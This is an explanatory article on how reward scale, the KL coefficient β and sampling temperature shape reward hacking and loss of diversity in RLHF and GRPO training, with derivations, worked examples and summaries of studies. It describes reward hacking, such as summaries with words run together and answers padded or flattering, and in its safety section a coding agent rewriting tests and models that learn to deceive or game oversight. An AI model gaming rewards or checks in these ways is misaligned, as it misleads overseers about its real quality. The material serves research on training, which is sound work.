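# How reward scale, temperature and sharpness affect reward hacking and loss of diversity in language models

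## What are reward scale, temperature and sharpness?

Developers train many language models with a reward, which is a numerical score for each answer the model writes. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Reward scale is the size of the reward differences between answers, relative to the penalty or noise also present in training. Temperature is a number that divides scores before a formula turns them into probabilities. A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal, and a low one concentrates them on the highest-scoring answers. Sharpness is how much a small difference in reward ends up changing an answer's probability.

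Developers want helpful and truthful answers, but they cannot ask a person to judge every answer that training produces. So they nearly always optimise a proxy reward, usually the output of another neural network, and hope that true quality rises with it. This works up to a point. How strongly training keeps optimising the proxy beyond that point depends partly on reward scale and temperature, which engineers mostly choose to keep training stable.

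### From preferences to a trained model

Such a proxy usually comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The fine-tuned model is the reference policy ("policy" is the reinforcement learning word for a model seen as a rule for choosing what to do next). The contractors then ranked batches of four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. Another network, the reward model, learned from these comparisons to give any answer a single score. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy so that its answers scored higher, while a penalty discouraged it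 from moving far from the reference policy.

The rankings contain choices and no scores. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, connects the two. In it, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid function σ turns any gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a large positive gap gives nearly 100%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible under this formula.

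If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the gap is 1, and the formula implies that people prefer A about 73% of the time. Adding 100 to both scores leaves the gap and the probability unchanged. Multiplying both scores by a positive number still ranks A above B, but it changes the gap and therefore the probability. Doubling the scores raises the probability to 88%, multiplying them by 5 raises it above 99%, and halving them lowers it to 62%.

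The offset of the raw scores is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written answers averaged zero. The scale is only partly arbitrary, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the scores as having "arbitrary scale and offset". Multiplying the scores changes how well the formula fits the data, so training favours roughly the scale at which the implied probabilities match how often people prefer the higher-scoring answer. This match is called calibration. Training constrains the scale only loosely. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained reward models of three sizes on the same summarisation data, and the standard deviation of the scores ranged from about 1.4 to 1.9. After training, an engineer can also multiply the scores by any number.

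The penalty in the last step of RLHF gives those numbers their force. The policy maximises

average proxy reward − β × KL divergence from the reference policy

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here, it is the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability for an answer to the reference policy's, averaged over answers the trained model writes. It is zero when the two models behave identically. At 10 nats (units of the natural logarithm), the trained model typically makes its own answers about 22,000 times more probable than the reference policy does. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the KL penalty as the most popular way to restrain RLHF as of 2026.

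The KL coefficient β sets how much extra reward is needed to offset the penalty for drifting from the reference model. At β = 0.05, one extra point of reward offsets the penalty for 20 nats of drift. If every score is doubled, the same improvement in the answer offsets 40 nats, and halving β has the same effect. Lambert shows that the policy that best solves this trade-off multiplies each answer's reference probability by the exponential of its reward divided by β, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This is why β is called the reward temperature and 1/β the reward strength.

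### Four ways to use the score

Most experiments in this area use one of two training algorithms. The first, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), scores the model's answers and compares each score with the prediction of a separate network, the critic. The difference is called the advantage. Training makes the tokens (word fragments) of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. PPO takes what *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) calls "small, stable steps" by removing the incentive to move a token's probability more than a set fraction, often 20%, from its value before the update.

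Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a critic. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation traces the method to DeepSeekMath, a project on mathematical reasoning.

The proxy can also affect a model's output without retraining. In best-of-n, the model generates n answers, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. A larger n searches more thoroughly for answers that the reward model scores highly.

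Reward-guided decoding applies the reward earlier, while the model is generating text. It adds a reward term to the model's own score for each candidate token and then samples as usual. A multiplier on that term sets the weight of the reward relative to the model's score.

### Reward hacking and mode collapse

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward by exploiting its errors, so that true quality stalls or falls. Huang and colleagues saw this while reproducing OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts. Two training runs of their smallest model, with a billion parameters, produced summaries that ran words together, such as "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". These runs achieved higher reward even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

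The penalty was on throughout both runs. The runs had drifted by about 50 and 85 nats, and at the β of 0.05 that Huang and colleagues used, the penalty subtracts 2.5 and 4.25 points of reward for that drift. The reward model evidently added more than that for text without spaces. Whether a given β restrains a model therefore depends on how many points the reward model's errors add, which depends on the reward scale.

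Mode collapse occurs when a model's outputs concentrate on a few answers even though others are as good. Zheng and colleagues describe a similar problem, which they call "pattern collapse". When they trained a chat model with a plain version of PPO, it settled into fixed ways of writing. Its answers became uniformly longer and its perplexity fell, meaning that its next-token predictions became more certain. Its reward kept rising, but neither people nor GPT-4 found its answers better, so the model was also hacking its reward.

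Reward hacking and loss of diversity can occur separately. A model that answers every request for a poem with the same decent poem has lost diversity without reward hacking. A model could also, in principle, hack its reward while keeping its outputs diverse, by finding many different ways to exploit the reward model.

### The settings

Seven settings matter most for what follows. Most of the example values come from TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* lists the library's PPO defaults. NVIDIA documents its own library in *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo*.

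| Setting | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward magnitude | Multiplies every score by a constant | NVIDIA: optional linear rescaling to a chosen range |
| Centring | Subtracts a baseline from the scores | Ouyang and colleagues: human-written answers average 0 |
| Normalisation | Divides scores by their spread | Hugging Face: on for GRPO, within each group; Hugging Face: off for PPO rewards |
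| Clipping | Cuts off scores beyond a limit | Zheng and colleagues: limits on both sides, after normalising |
| KL coefficient (β) | Sets the price of drift from the reference policy | Hugging Face: 0.05 for PPO; Hugging Face: 0 for GRPO |
| Sampling temperature | Divides the model's logits (its raw token scores) during generation | Hugging Face: 0.7 for PPO; Hugging Face: 1.0 for GRPO |
| Number of samples | Sets how many answers compete for the same prompt | Hugging Face: 8 for GRPO |

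Some of these terms are easy to confuse. Reward clipping caps the score, so the reward is bounded. PPO's clipping limits the size of an update without changing the score, and the default of 0.2 in many configuration files refers to this kind of clipping. Sampling temperature is also different from reward temperature, β. Raising the sampling temperature flattens the probabilities of every choice the model makes, including spelling and punctuation, whereas β affects only the preferences that the reward has introduced.

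Rewards can be centred in several ways. Ouyang and colleagues subtract one constant from every score, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide* subtracts the average score of the current model's answers. In a narrower sense, a centred reward is the score of an answer minus the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. A constant shift cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula, but it can matter in practice. For example, Huang and colleagues give a fixed score of −1 to any summary that fails to end properly. This penalises such summaries if ordinary ones score around 0, but rewards them if ordinary ones score around −5.

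### Why these settings are easy to miss

The default values for these settings are publicly documented, but few people who run a training script choose each one deliberately. If a developer moves a reward model from TRL's PPO trainer to its GRPO trainer and accepts the defaults, the KL coefficient drops from 0.05 to 0, normalisation by the group's spread is turned on, and the sampling temperature rises from 0.7 to 1.0. Another open-source library, verl, also turns its KL loss off by default, but lists a coefficient of 0.001 for use with GRPO.

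Hugging Face explains its default of zero by citing recent studies in which GRPO trained well without a KL term, and adds that leaving the term out has become common practice. Lambert, however, describes the KL penalty as the most popular restraint. The two are probably describing different work. The studies Hugging Face cites mostly train models to reason about problems whose answers a program can check, while Lambert is writing about RLHF, where the score comes from a learned and fallible reward model. Someone doing RLHF can therefore end up using a default suited to checkable problems without noticing.

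Zheng and colleagues, citing an earlier large study of reinforcement learning, note that research papers leave out many of the design decisions that performance depends on. Their own paper tries to supply these details, as does one by Huang and colleagues, which lists more than 20 implementation details.

Even when a paper reports β, that value alone may not show how strongly the model was restrained, because other settings affect the same trade-off between reward and drift. Doubling the reward magnitude has the same effect on this trade-off as halving β. Normalisation also rescales the scores, by a factor that depends on the answers in the batch. Huang and colleagues list a β of 0.05 for all three of their model sizes, but the scores of their largest reward model were about 40% more spread out than those of the middle one, so the same β was a weaker restraint when measured against that spread.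 Hugging Face also warns that, with normalisation off, the size of each GRPO update depends directly on the raw scale of the reward.

### Why they bear on safety

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces reward hacking to three interacting causes. Developers reduce complicated human aims to a simple score. Strong optimisation then drives the model towards cases where that score is wrong. And when developers update the model and its evaluator together, the two can end up with the same blind spots. Scale, temperature and sharpness are part of the second cause, optimisation, because they help set how strongly a model exploits any errors in the score.

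Reward models tend to favour long answers and answers that agree with the user, so models optimised against them learn to pad and flatter. Agents that act through software can do more serious harm. For example, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests may rewrite the tests. Wang and colleagues also review evidence that models which learn harmless-looking shortcuts can go on to deceive people or game the oversight meant to catch them. How often this happens outside experiments is less certain. If it does happen, a setting chosen to keep the training loss smooth can also affect whether the model behaves safely.

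The survey's remedies include several of the settings in the table: limits on drift from the reference policy, bounded and centred rewards, and limits on how heavily best-of-n relies on the proxy. Wang and colleagues warn that lowering the pressure does not fix an unreliable reward, and that a reshaped reward will still fail if the pressure is too high.

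## Why is a larger reward the same as a lower temperature?

In theory, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the KL coefficient β, because the best possible policy depends only on the reward divided by β. A short algebraic proof of this also gives the exact probability of each answer under that policy, so we can calculate when a stronger reward will improve a model or ruin it.

### Deriving the best policy

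Take a single prompt. Let π(y) be the probability that the trained model gives answer y, π_ref(y) the reference policy's probability for it, and r(y) its proxy reward. Training looks for the π that maximises

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

E stands for an average over the trained model's answers, and the KL divergence is E[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))], so the two terms combine into one:

J(π) = −β · E[ log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) ) ]

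The expression under π(y) would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Let Z be its sum over all answers, and divide by it:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Replacing π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) with Z · π*(y) in the objective gives

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

Training cannot change the first term, which contains only the reference policy, the rewards and β. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the only optimal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives essentially this proof and traces the objective to control theory from the 2000s. The proof requires only that β is positive and the rewards have an upper limit. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes π* as the reference policy tilted toward high-reward answers. Physicists call the same formula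 the Gibbs distribution, with temperature in place of β.

The reward and β appear in π* only as r/β, so doubling r gives the same policy as halving β. The same follows from the objective J, because doubling both r and β doubles J for every policy and leaves the best policy unchanged. Adding a constant to every reward multiplies Z and the numerator by the same factor, so π* doesn't change.

Z is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute for a language model. It cancels, however, when the comparison is between two answers, a and b:

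log(π*(a)/π*(b)) = log(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β

If the reference policy makes one answer more probable than another, a large enough reward gap divided by β can reverse that order. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a small artificial problem. One group of answers had a reward of 0.75, another had a reward of 1, and the reference policy made the first about 6.7 times as probable. The formula predicts that the two groups become equally probable at a β of about 0.132, and the trained policies switched from the first group to the second between 0.15 and 0.10.

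The formula also limits how far the model can drift. If all rewards lie between 0 and B, then Z is at least 1, its logarithm is at least 0, and

KL(π*‖π_ref) = E[r(y)]/β − log Z ≤ B/β

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a bound of this order in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* and use B, the ceiling on the reward, to control drift. Doubling B loosens the bound exactly as much as halving β does.

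### A worked example

Suppose that for some prompt 89.9% of the reference policy's answers are ordinary, with a reward of 0. Another 10% are good, with a reward of 2. The last 0.1% are flawed, but the reward model overrates them and gives them 6. Suppose also that the good answers deserve their 2, while the flawed ones are really worth 0, no more than the ordinary ones. The formula for π* then gives:

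| | Ordinary | Good | Flawed | Average proxy reward | Average true quality | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 75.5% | 22.8% | 1.7% | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| β = 1 | 44.0% | 36.2% | 19.8% | 1.91 | 0.72 | 1.20 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.5% | 3.2% | 96.2% | 5.84 | 0.06 | 6.55 |

Down the table, the proxy reward keeps rising, while true quality rises and then falls, ending below where it started. Doubling the reward model's scores while keeping β at 1 would move us from the third row to the fourth, even though the model would still rank answers identically.

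The good answers' share rises and then falls because of a general property of the tilt. Lowering β makes an answer more probable only while its reward is above the current average. At β = 1 the average is 1.91, just below the good answers' reward of 2, so their share is almost at its peak. When β falls a little further, the flawed answers raise the average above 2, and the good answers become less probable too. The reference policy makes good answers a hundred times as likely as flawed ones, but the reward gap of 4 favors the flawed answers by a factor of exp(4/β). That factor reaches 100 at a β of about 0.87, where the two kinds are equally likely.

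All three drifts are within the bound, which is 3, 6 and 12 nats for the three values of β. The 12-nat bound still allows the collapse in the last row, because moving all the probability onto an answer that began at 0.1% takes only 6.9 nats.

If no answers were overrated, a stronger reward would only help. Wang, Lin and colleagues give an example in which a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and a user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. At β = 1, training on those values raises the neutral answer's share only to 23%. Tripling the gap between the rewards, which is equivalent to dividing β by three, raises it to 69%. So whether a reward is too strong depends on whether some rare answer has a badly inflated score, which can't be determined from r or β.

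### The Bayesian reading

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this formula as Bayesian inference, and much later work builds on that interpretation. In Bayesian inference, a reasoner multiplies a prior distribution by the strength of the evidence to get a posterior. In this interpretation, the reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, with β as its temperature, and π* is the posterior. The paper also notes that β can be absorbed into r.

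Their appendix gives an example in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1. Then exp(r) is that probability, and π* is the reference policy's distribution over texts, updated by Bayes' rule on the condition that the text is inoffensive. The KL penalty then needs no separate justification as a safeguard, because it is the term that makes this update correct.

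Doubling the reward squares exp(r/β), which has the same effect as a second, independent observer reporting the same evidence. Because there is no second observer, the model becomes more confident than the evidence warrants. In the worked example, lowering β from 2 to 0.5 counts the reward model's scores four times, including its mistake about the flawed answers. At the extreme, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes training to convergence with no penalty as an "infinite update".

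Korbak and colleagues concede that the interpretation offers limited guidance on choosing β when the reward is an arbitrary score, as it usually is. For rewards that are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, Dymetman suggests choosing a target fraction of correct answers and calculating β from it. To reach 90% correct, β must be 0.23 if the reference policy is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. So even with the reward scale fixed, the same β can lead to quite different accuracy in two models.

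### Where the equivalence breaks down

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between aiming for the wrong distribution and failing to reach the intended one. The discussion so far concerns only the target distribution. Training often fails to reach it, although the equivalence between r and β still holds under some kinds of failure.

One such failure occurs when the network cannot represent π*. Dymetman built a small example with three-token sequences and a vocabulary of three, where a sequence was correct if its first and last tokens matched. The model chose the last token by looking only at the middle one, so it could not learn the rule properly. At a reward strength of 10, it put 97% of its probability on one sequence, although nine were correct and the exact optimum would have covered them all. The formula for π* fails badly here, but doubling the rewards would still be the same as halving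 β, because both changes give objectives that rank the available policies in the same order.

Stopping early does break the equivalence. With doubled rewards, the objective is

E[2r] − β · KL = 2 · (E[r] − (β/2) · KL)

Doubling the rewards gives the same objective as halving β, multiplied by 2. Under plain gradient ascent, that factor of 2 has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. A run with doubled rewards and a run with halved β therefore have the same optimum, but the first approaches it faster, so the resulting models differ if both runs stop after the same number of steps. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that gradients vanish when a model's answers all earn nearly the same reward, so a model trained with very small rewards may hardly change.

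Developers also rarely train models to convergence, as Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) note in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*. The length of a run, like β, therefore partly limits how far the policy drifts from the starting model. In the experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), true quality, as scored by a stronger "gold" reward model, depended only on this drift. A KL penalty made the gold score level off sooner but did not improve it at any given drift, much like stopping early. Without a penalty, drift grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so twice the training meant about four times the drift. The result about the penalty may be sensitive to other settings, according to the paper.

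Adam and AdamW, the usual optimisers for language models, divide each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which removes the factor of 2 almost entirely. With a KL penalty, doubling the rewards then has almost the same effect as halving β, as the theory predicts. Without a penalty, doubling the rewards has almost no effect. Normalising advantages divides them by the spread of each group's rewards, which cancels any constant multiplier before the penalty is applied, so doubling the rewards has no effect, though halving β still does.

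PPO's clipping also limits how far the policy moves, independently of β. Once a token's probability has changed by the maximum that clipping allows in an update, a larger reward does not change it further. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* points out that PPO in effect penalises distance from a recent version of the policy, which also makes drift from the original model much slower. Two PPO runs with the same r/β can therefore produce different policies if their clipping or number of updates differs.

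### Training without a penalty

At β = 0, the ratio r/β is undefined. The optimal policy then gives only the highest-reward answers, regardless of the reward's scale. In the worked example, those answers are all flawed.

With right-or-wrong rewards, setting β to zero also differs from making it very small. As β approaches zero, π* approaches the reference policy restricted to correct answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged. Dymetman observes that at exactly zero, every mixture of correct answers is equally good, including always giving the same one. The mixture the model ends up with then depends on the training process. According to the theoretical analysis in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the model collapses onto the valid strategies that were most probable at the start of training.

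Even so, *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites four recent works that report better performance without the penalty. The developers of the open-weight model *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varied the penalty's strength by domain and found that a weak penalty, or none, could work better for mathematics. In contrast, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that, in small models trained from scratch, GRPO collapsed without a penalty when reward came only at the end of a task, with errors increasing as training went on. However, that penalty was measured against the model that had generated the current batch, so the result is more about stability than about staying close to an original model.

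*Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues for keeping the penalty in long runs, but found that it eventually dominated the objective and the model stopped improving. The remedy was to reset the reference policy to a recent copy of the trained model, so that β penalized drift from that copy instead of from the original model. If each stage reached its optimum, two stages would multiply the original probabilities by exp(2r/β), so one reset would be equivalent to halving β. In the worked example, four stages at a cautious β of 2 would end at 96.2% flawed answers, the same as a single run at 0.5. Real stages stop short of their optima, so the effect is probably smaller, but the total drift can still be far larger than the stated β suggests.

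### How the penalty is estimated

Two runs with the same β may apply different penalties. Computing the KL divergence exactly over all possible answers is infeasible, so training code estimates it from samples. Three estimators are common. Let ℓ be log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for an answer y sampled from the current model π.

| Estimator | Formula | Correct on average? | Effect when the code differentiates it as part of the loss |
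|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | ℓ | Yes | No penalty on average |
| K2 | ℓ²/2 | No | The intended penalty |
| K3 | exp(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ | Yes | A penalty on the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref‖π) |

The last column comes from *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025). Changing the model affects the KL divergence by altering ℓ for each answer and by altering which answers the model writes. Automatic differentiation of the estimate captures only the first effect. For K1, the gradient from that effect averages to zero, so the code adds noise but does not restrain the model, whatever the value of β. K2 is a biased estimate of the divergence but has the right gradient.

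PPO for language models usually avoids the problem by putting K1 in the reward. As *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) sets out, it replaces each reward r with r − β · ℓ and then trains as usual. GRPO puts K3 in the loss. For a single choice, Tang and Munos show, this leads to a different optimum:

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is a number, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. Doubling r still equals halving β, but the policy is no longer an exponential tilt, and the difference can be large. In the worked example at β = 2, the intended penalty leaves flawed answers at 1.7%. The reversed one gives them about 65%, with a drift of 3.9 nats that breaks the bound of 3. The reversed penalty mainly punishes a model for abandoning answers the reference policy would give, and does little to stop it from inflating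 a rare one. Real answers consist of many tokens, and Tang and Munos add that the token-by-token version of K3 does not match the gradient of any divergence between whole answers, so these figures are only a guide.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared the four arrangements by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. K1 in the loss often made training unstable, and where training stayed stable the results resembled those with no penalty, as the theory predicts. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β tested, from 0.05 to 1. The other two arrangements were stable, and K1 in the reward did better than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage with Qwen was about 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions, which were outside the training. With Llama, most of the gain was in mathematics.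 A program checked the answers, so the experiments show which penalty trains a better solver, but not which one best restrains a model with a faulty reward.

One fix, used in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, is to multiply K3 by the ratio between the current model's probability for a token and that of the model that generated it, which removes the bias in the gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a hybrid that takes its value from K3 and its gradient from K2. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) offers an unbiased estimator of both the divergence and its gradient. Even a correct formula can become biased in use, because the code that generates answers in bulk often runs an older version of the model than the one being updated. Shah and colleagues found that all four of their arrangements were biased in that setting, though K1 in the reward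 and K3 in the loss still kept training stable where runs without a penalty failed.

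## Does a larger reward scale make a model's answers less varied?

A larger reward scale makes a model's answers less varied when equally good answers earn different rewards, because the best policy turns a small gap in reward into a very large gap in probability. When the answers earn the same reward, the scale should make no difference, because the best policy keeps the reference policy's mixture of correct answers. Models trained on equal rewards often lose variety anyway, because training does not reach that best policy.

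### Unequal rewards

Suppose the reference policy gives two answers the same probability, and their rewards differ by 0.1. Under the optimal policy, the higher-reward answer is exp(0.1/β) times as likely as the other. This ratio is about 7 at β = 0.05 and 22,000 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues call a common setting, it is about 10^43.

Reward models produce much bigger gaps than 0.1. In the summarisation experiments described earlier, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.4 to 1.9, so a one-point gap between two decent summaries would be common. At β = 0.05, one point makes the favoured summary about 485 million times as likely. If that point reflects only noise or an arbitrary preference in the reward model, the language model will almost never produce the other summary, even though it is no worse.

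Raising β preserves variety, but it also makes bad answers more likely. Suppose two good answers have rewards of 1 and 0.9, a bad one has a reward of 0, and all three are equally likely at first. To keep the good answers within a factor of two of each other, β must be at least 0.144, and at that value the bad answer is 512 times less likely than the weaker good one. If the weaker good answer scores only 0.6, β must be at least 0.58, and the bad answer is then more than a third as likely as the weaker good one. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant cannot improve this trade-off, because it widens both gaps by the same factor. The trade-off depends on how evenly the reward model scores good answers, compared with how far below them it scores bad ones.

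GX-Chen and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they trained a toy policy over 100 options. With a small β, the policy concentrated on the highest-reward option, and with a large β, it covered the good options better but left more probability on poor ones.

Their experiments on drug design also varied the reward scale. REINVENT, an established method, trains a language model to write molecules as text and multiplies the reward by a constant called sigma. When they raised sigma from 128 to 512, the number of high-reward molecules that were clearly unlike one another fell from 67 to 55 on one task. On a second task it fell from 35 to 33, which is within the variation between runs. The fourfold increase therefore reduced diversity less than the exponential might suggest. However, a sigma of 128 already corresponds to a β of about 0.008, and each run stopped after 10,000 reward evaluations,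 probably well short of its optimum.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove that the best policy concentrates on one strategy to any desired degree if the reward gap divided by β is large enough. Under a KL penalty, the formula for the best policy implies that an answer that starts at 1% reaches 99% if its reward is 9.2β higher than every other answer's, which is less than 0.01 points at β = 0.001. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It proves that the best policy gives every answer a probability above zero, and infers that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but it doesn't support the inference, because an answer with a probability of 10^−43 also counts as above zero and nobody will ever see it.

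### Equal rewards

When a program checks the answers, each correct one typically earns a reward of 1 and each incorrect one 0. Two correct answers then have no reward gap for β to amplify, so if the reference policy produces one nine times as often as the other, the best policy does too. Raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 10 makes correct answers more common in total but doesn't change their proportions relative to one another.

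GX-Chen and colleagues still describe this as collapse by design, because they count a policy as diverse only if all its high-reward answers are likely. But when the rewards are equal, the concentration comes entirely from the reference policy, not from the objective.

The best policy raises the chance of a correct answer on every problem, so it should also raise pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that pass@k frequently falls in this kind of training, even as single-attempt accuracy improves. Poor generalisation to new problems could explain some of that fall, but the best policy could not have a lower pass@k on the training problems.

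GX-Chen and colleagues showed the same thing with a very simple task. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random, and gave either answer a reward of 1 if the format was right. They tried several values of β and several random seeds. Most runs learned the format, but all except one ordinary run ended up printing a single number. Most settled on 1, which the base model already preferred, and the rest settled on 2. The best policy would have kept the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so it could not have favored 2.

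### When training collapses further than it has to

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They consider a model that chooses directly among a few outcomes and follows the gradient of its average reward, without a penalty. If outcome i has probability p_i and advantage a_i, then

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

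Each outcome's advantage is multiplied by its current probability, so common outcomes get larger updates than rare ones.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 10% and a wrong answer 60%. The average reward is 0.4, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.6. The first gets an update of 0.18 and the second only 0.06, so the model increasingly favors the first although it is no better. If we follow the equation until the model is 99% accurate, the first answer becomes 24 times as likely as the second, up from 3 times at the start. Doubling the rewards only makes this happen twice as fast, so here the reward scale affects variety only by changing how far a run gets before it stops.

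The equation does not establish Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that maximising expected reward itself causes the concentration, whatever the algorithm or regularisation. At a given accuracy, a model that prefers one correct answer to another by 24 to 1 earns the same average reward as one that prefers it by 3 to 1, so moving between these ratios does not improve the objective. The multiplication by p_i comes from ordinary gradient ascent on the logits. An update that changed each log-probability by its advantage alone would keep the ratio at 3 to 1. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the concentration to the optimisation and not to the binary reward. Language models are trained by gradient ascent, so the practical effect is much the same under either explanation. But the distinction matters when a KL penalty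 is added, because the objective then has a single optimum, where the ratio is again 3 to 1.

The effect also appears when a model takes several steps to reach an outcome. Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. A model trained with GRPO reached both early in training but eventually went to the first nearly 100% of the time, even with a bonus for keeping its choices random.

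A model can also collapse because it cannot represent the best policy. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies. One is right 93% of the time and spreads its correct answers almost as the reference policy does. The other is right 98% of the time but gives a single answer 88% of the time. By these figures, the concentrated policy scores higher once β falls below about 0.064. At β = 0.02, the gain from its five extra points of accuracy is about three times the penalty for its extra drift. If a network can reach only policies like these two, a larger reward scale reduces variety, even though every correct answer earns the same reward. The same mechanism explains the collapse of Dymetman's three-token model, described in the previous section.

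Losing variety may eventually make a model less accurate too. Huang, Xu and Li trained models from the Qwen and Phi families on reasoning problems using GRPO, two related algorithms, and GRPO with two kinds of penalty. In all five cases accuracy rose for a while and then dropped abruptly. They argue that this happens because training concentrates on one strategy per problem, while solving many different problems requires a range of strategies. They define a strategy as a group of answers that the same updates strengthen or weaken together, and in a check on mathematics problems these groups matched recognisable solution methods. The theorem behind this explanation assumes idealised conditions about learning rate and answer length, and allows for occasional runs that do not collapse. The evidence for the accuracy drops themselves is stronger, because they appeared across algorithms and model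 families.

### How much variety a KL penalty saves

Measuring this loss requires a rule for when two correct answers count as different. d'Aliberti and colleagues built a benchmark, ModeBench, that uses a program to check each answer and identify which solution it gives, so a reworded answer does not count as a new one. Its five kinds of problem include colouring a graph, writing a small Python function and choosing ingredients that meet nutritional limits.

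Counting the different correct answers in a sample can mislead. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time and splits its correct answers evenly between two solutions. Eight attempts yield about 1.1 different solutions on average. After training, the model is right 90% of the time, but 95% of its correct answers give the same solution. Eight attempts now yield about 1.3 different solutions, so the count has risen even though the model has become much more repetitive. d'Aliberti and colleagues therefore measure the probability that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions, which I'll call pairwise diversity. In this example, it falls from 0.5 to about 0.1.

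Pairwise diversity fell in 14 of 15 comparisons when Qwen2.5-3B was trained with three algorithms on the five kinds of problem. The most extreme case was a smaller model on the Python task. Its eight attempts at a problem produced 7.99 different strings on average before training and only one by the end. Commercial models' answers also show little variety. GPT-5.6 Sol coloured every graph correctly in one test, but eight attempts gave only 1.16 different colourings on average. Its training is not public, so we cannot tell from this result whether reinforcement learning was responsible.

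d'Aliberti and colleagues then added a KL penalty to Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, and tried six values of β from 0.001 to 0.3 on a model with half a billion parameters. On the ingredients task, the strongest penalty worked very well. Pairwise diversity was 0.931, about the same as the 0.91 of the untrained model, and pass@8 was 0.825. Without the penalty, diversity had fallen to zero. On a task that involved choosing the steps to solve an equation, the same penalty gave a diversity of only 0.099 and held pass@8 down to 0.207. A rival method without the penalty reached 0.816.

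The formula for the best policy helps to explain both results. With right-or-wrong rewards, it multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), which is 28 at β = 0.3. A model that starts out right 1% of the time can then reach only 22%, while one that starts at 30% can reach 92%. So a strong penalty allows high accuracy only if the model is already fairly accurate, and it preserves variety only if the model's answers are already varied. Under the formula, β should not affect the mixture of correct answers. It did on the ingredients task, which suggests that the penalty helped by limiting the drift that training adds, and not by changing the optimum.

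### Mode-anchored reward augmentation

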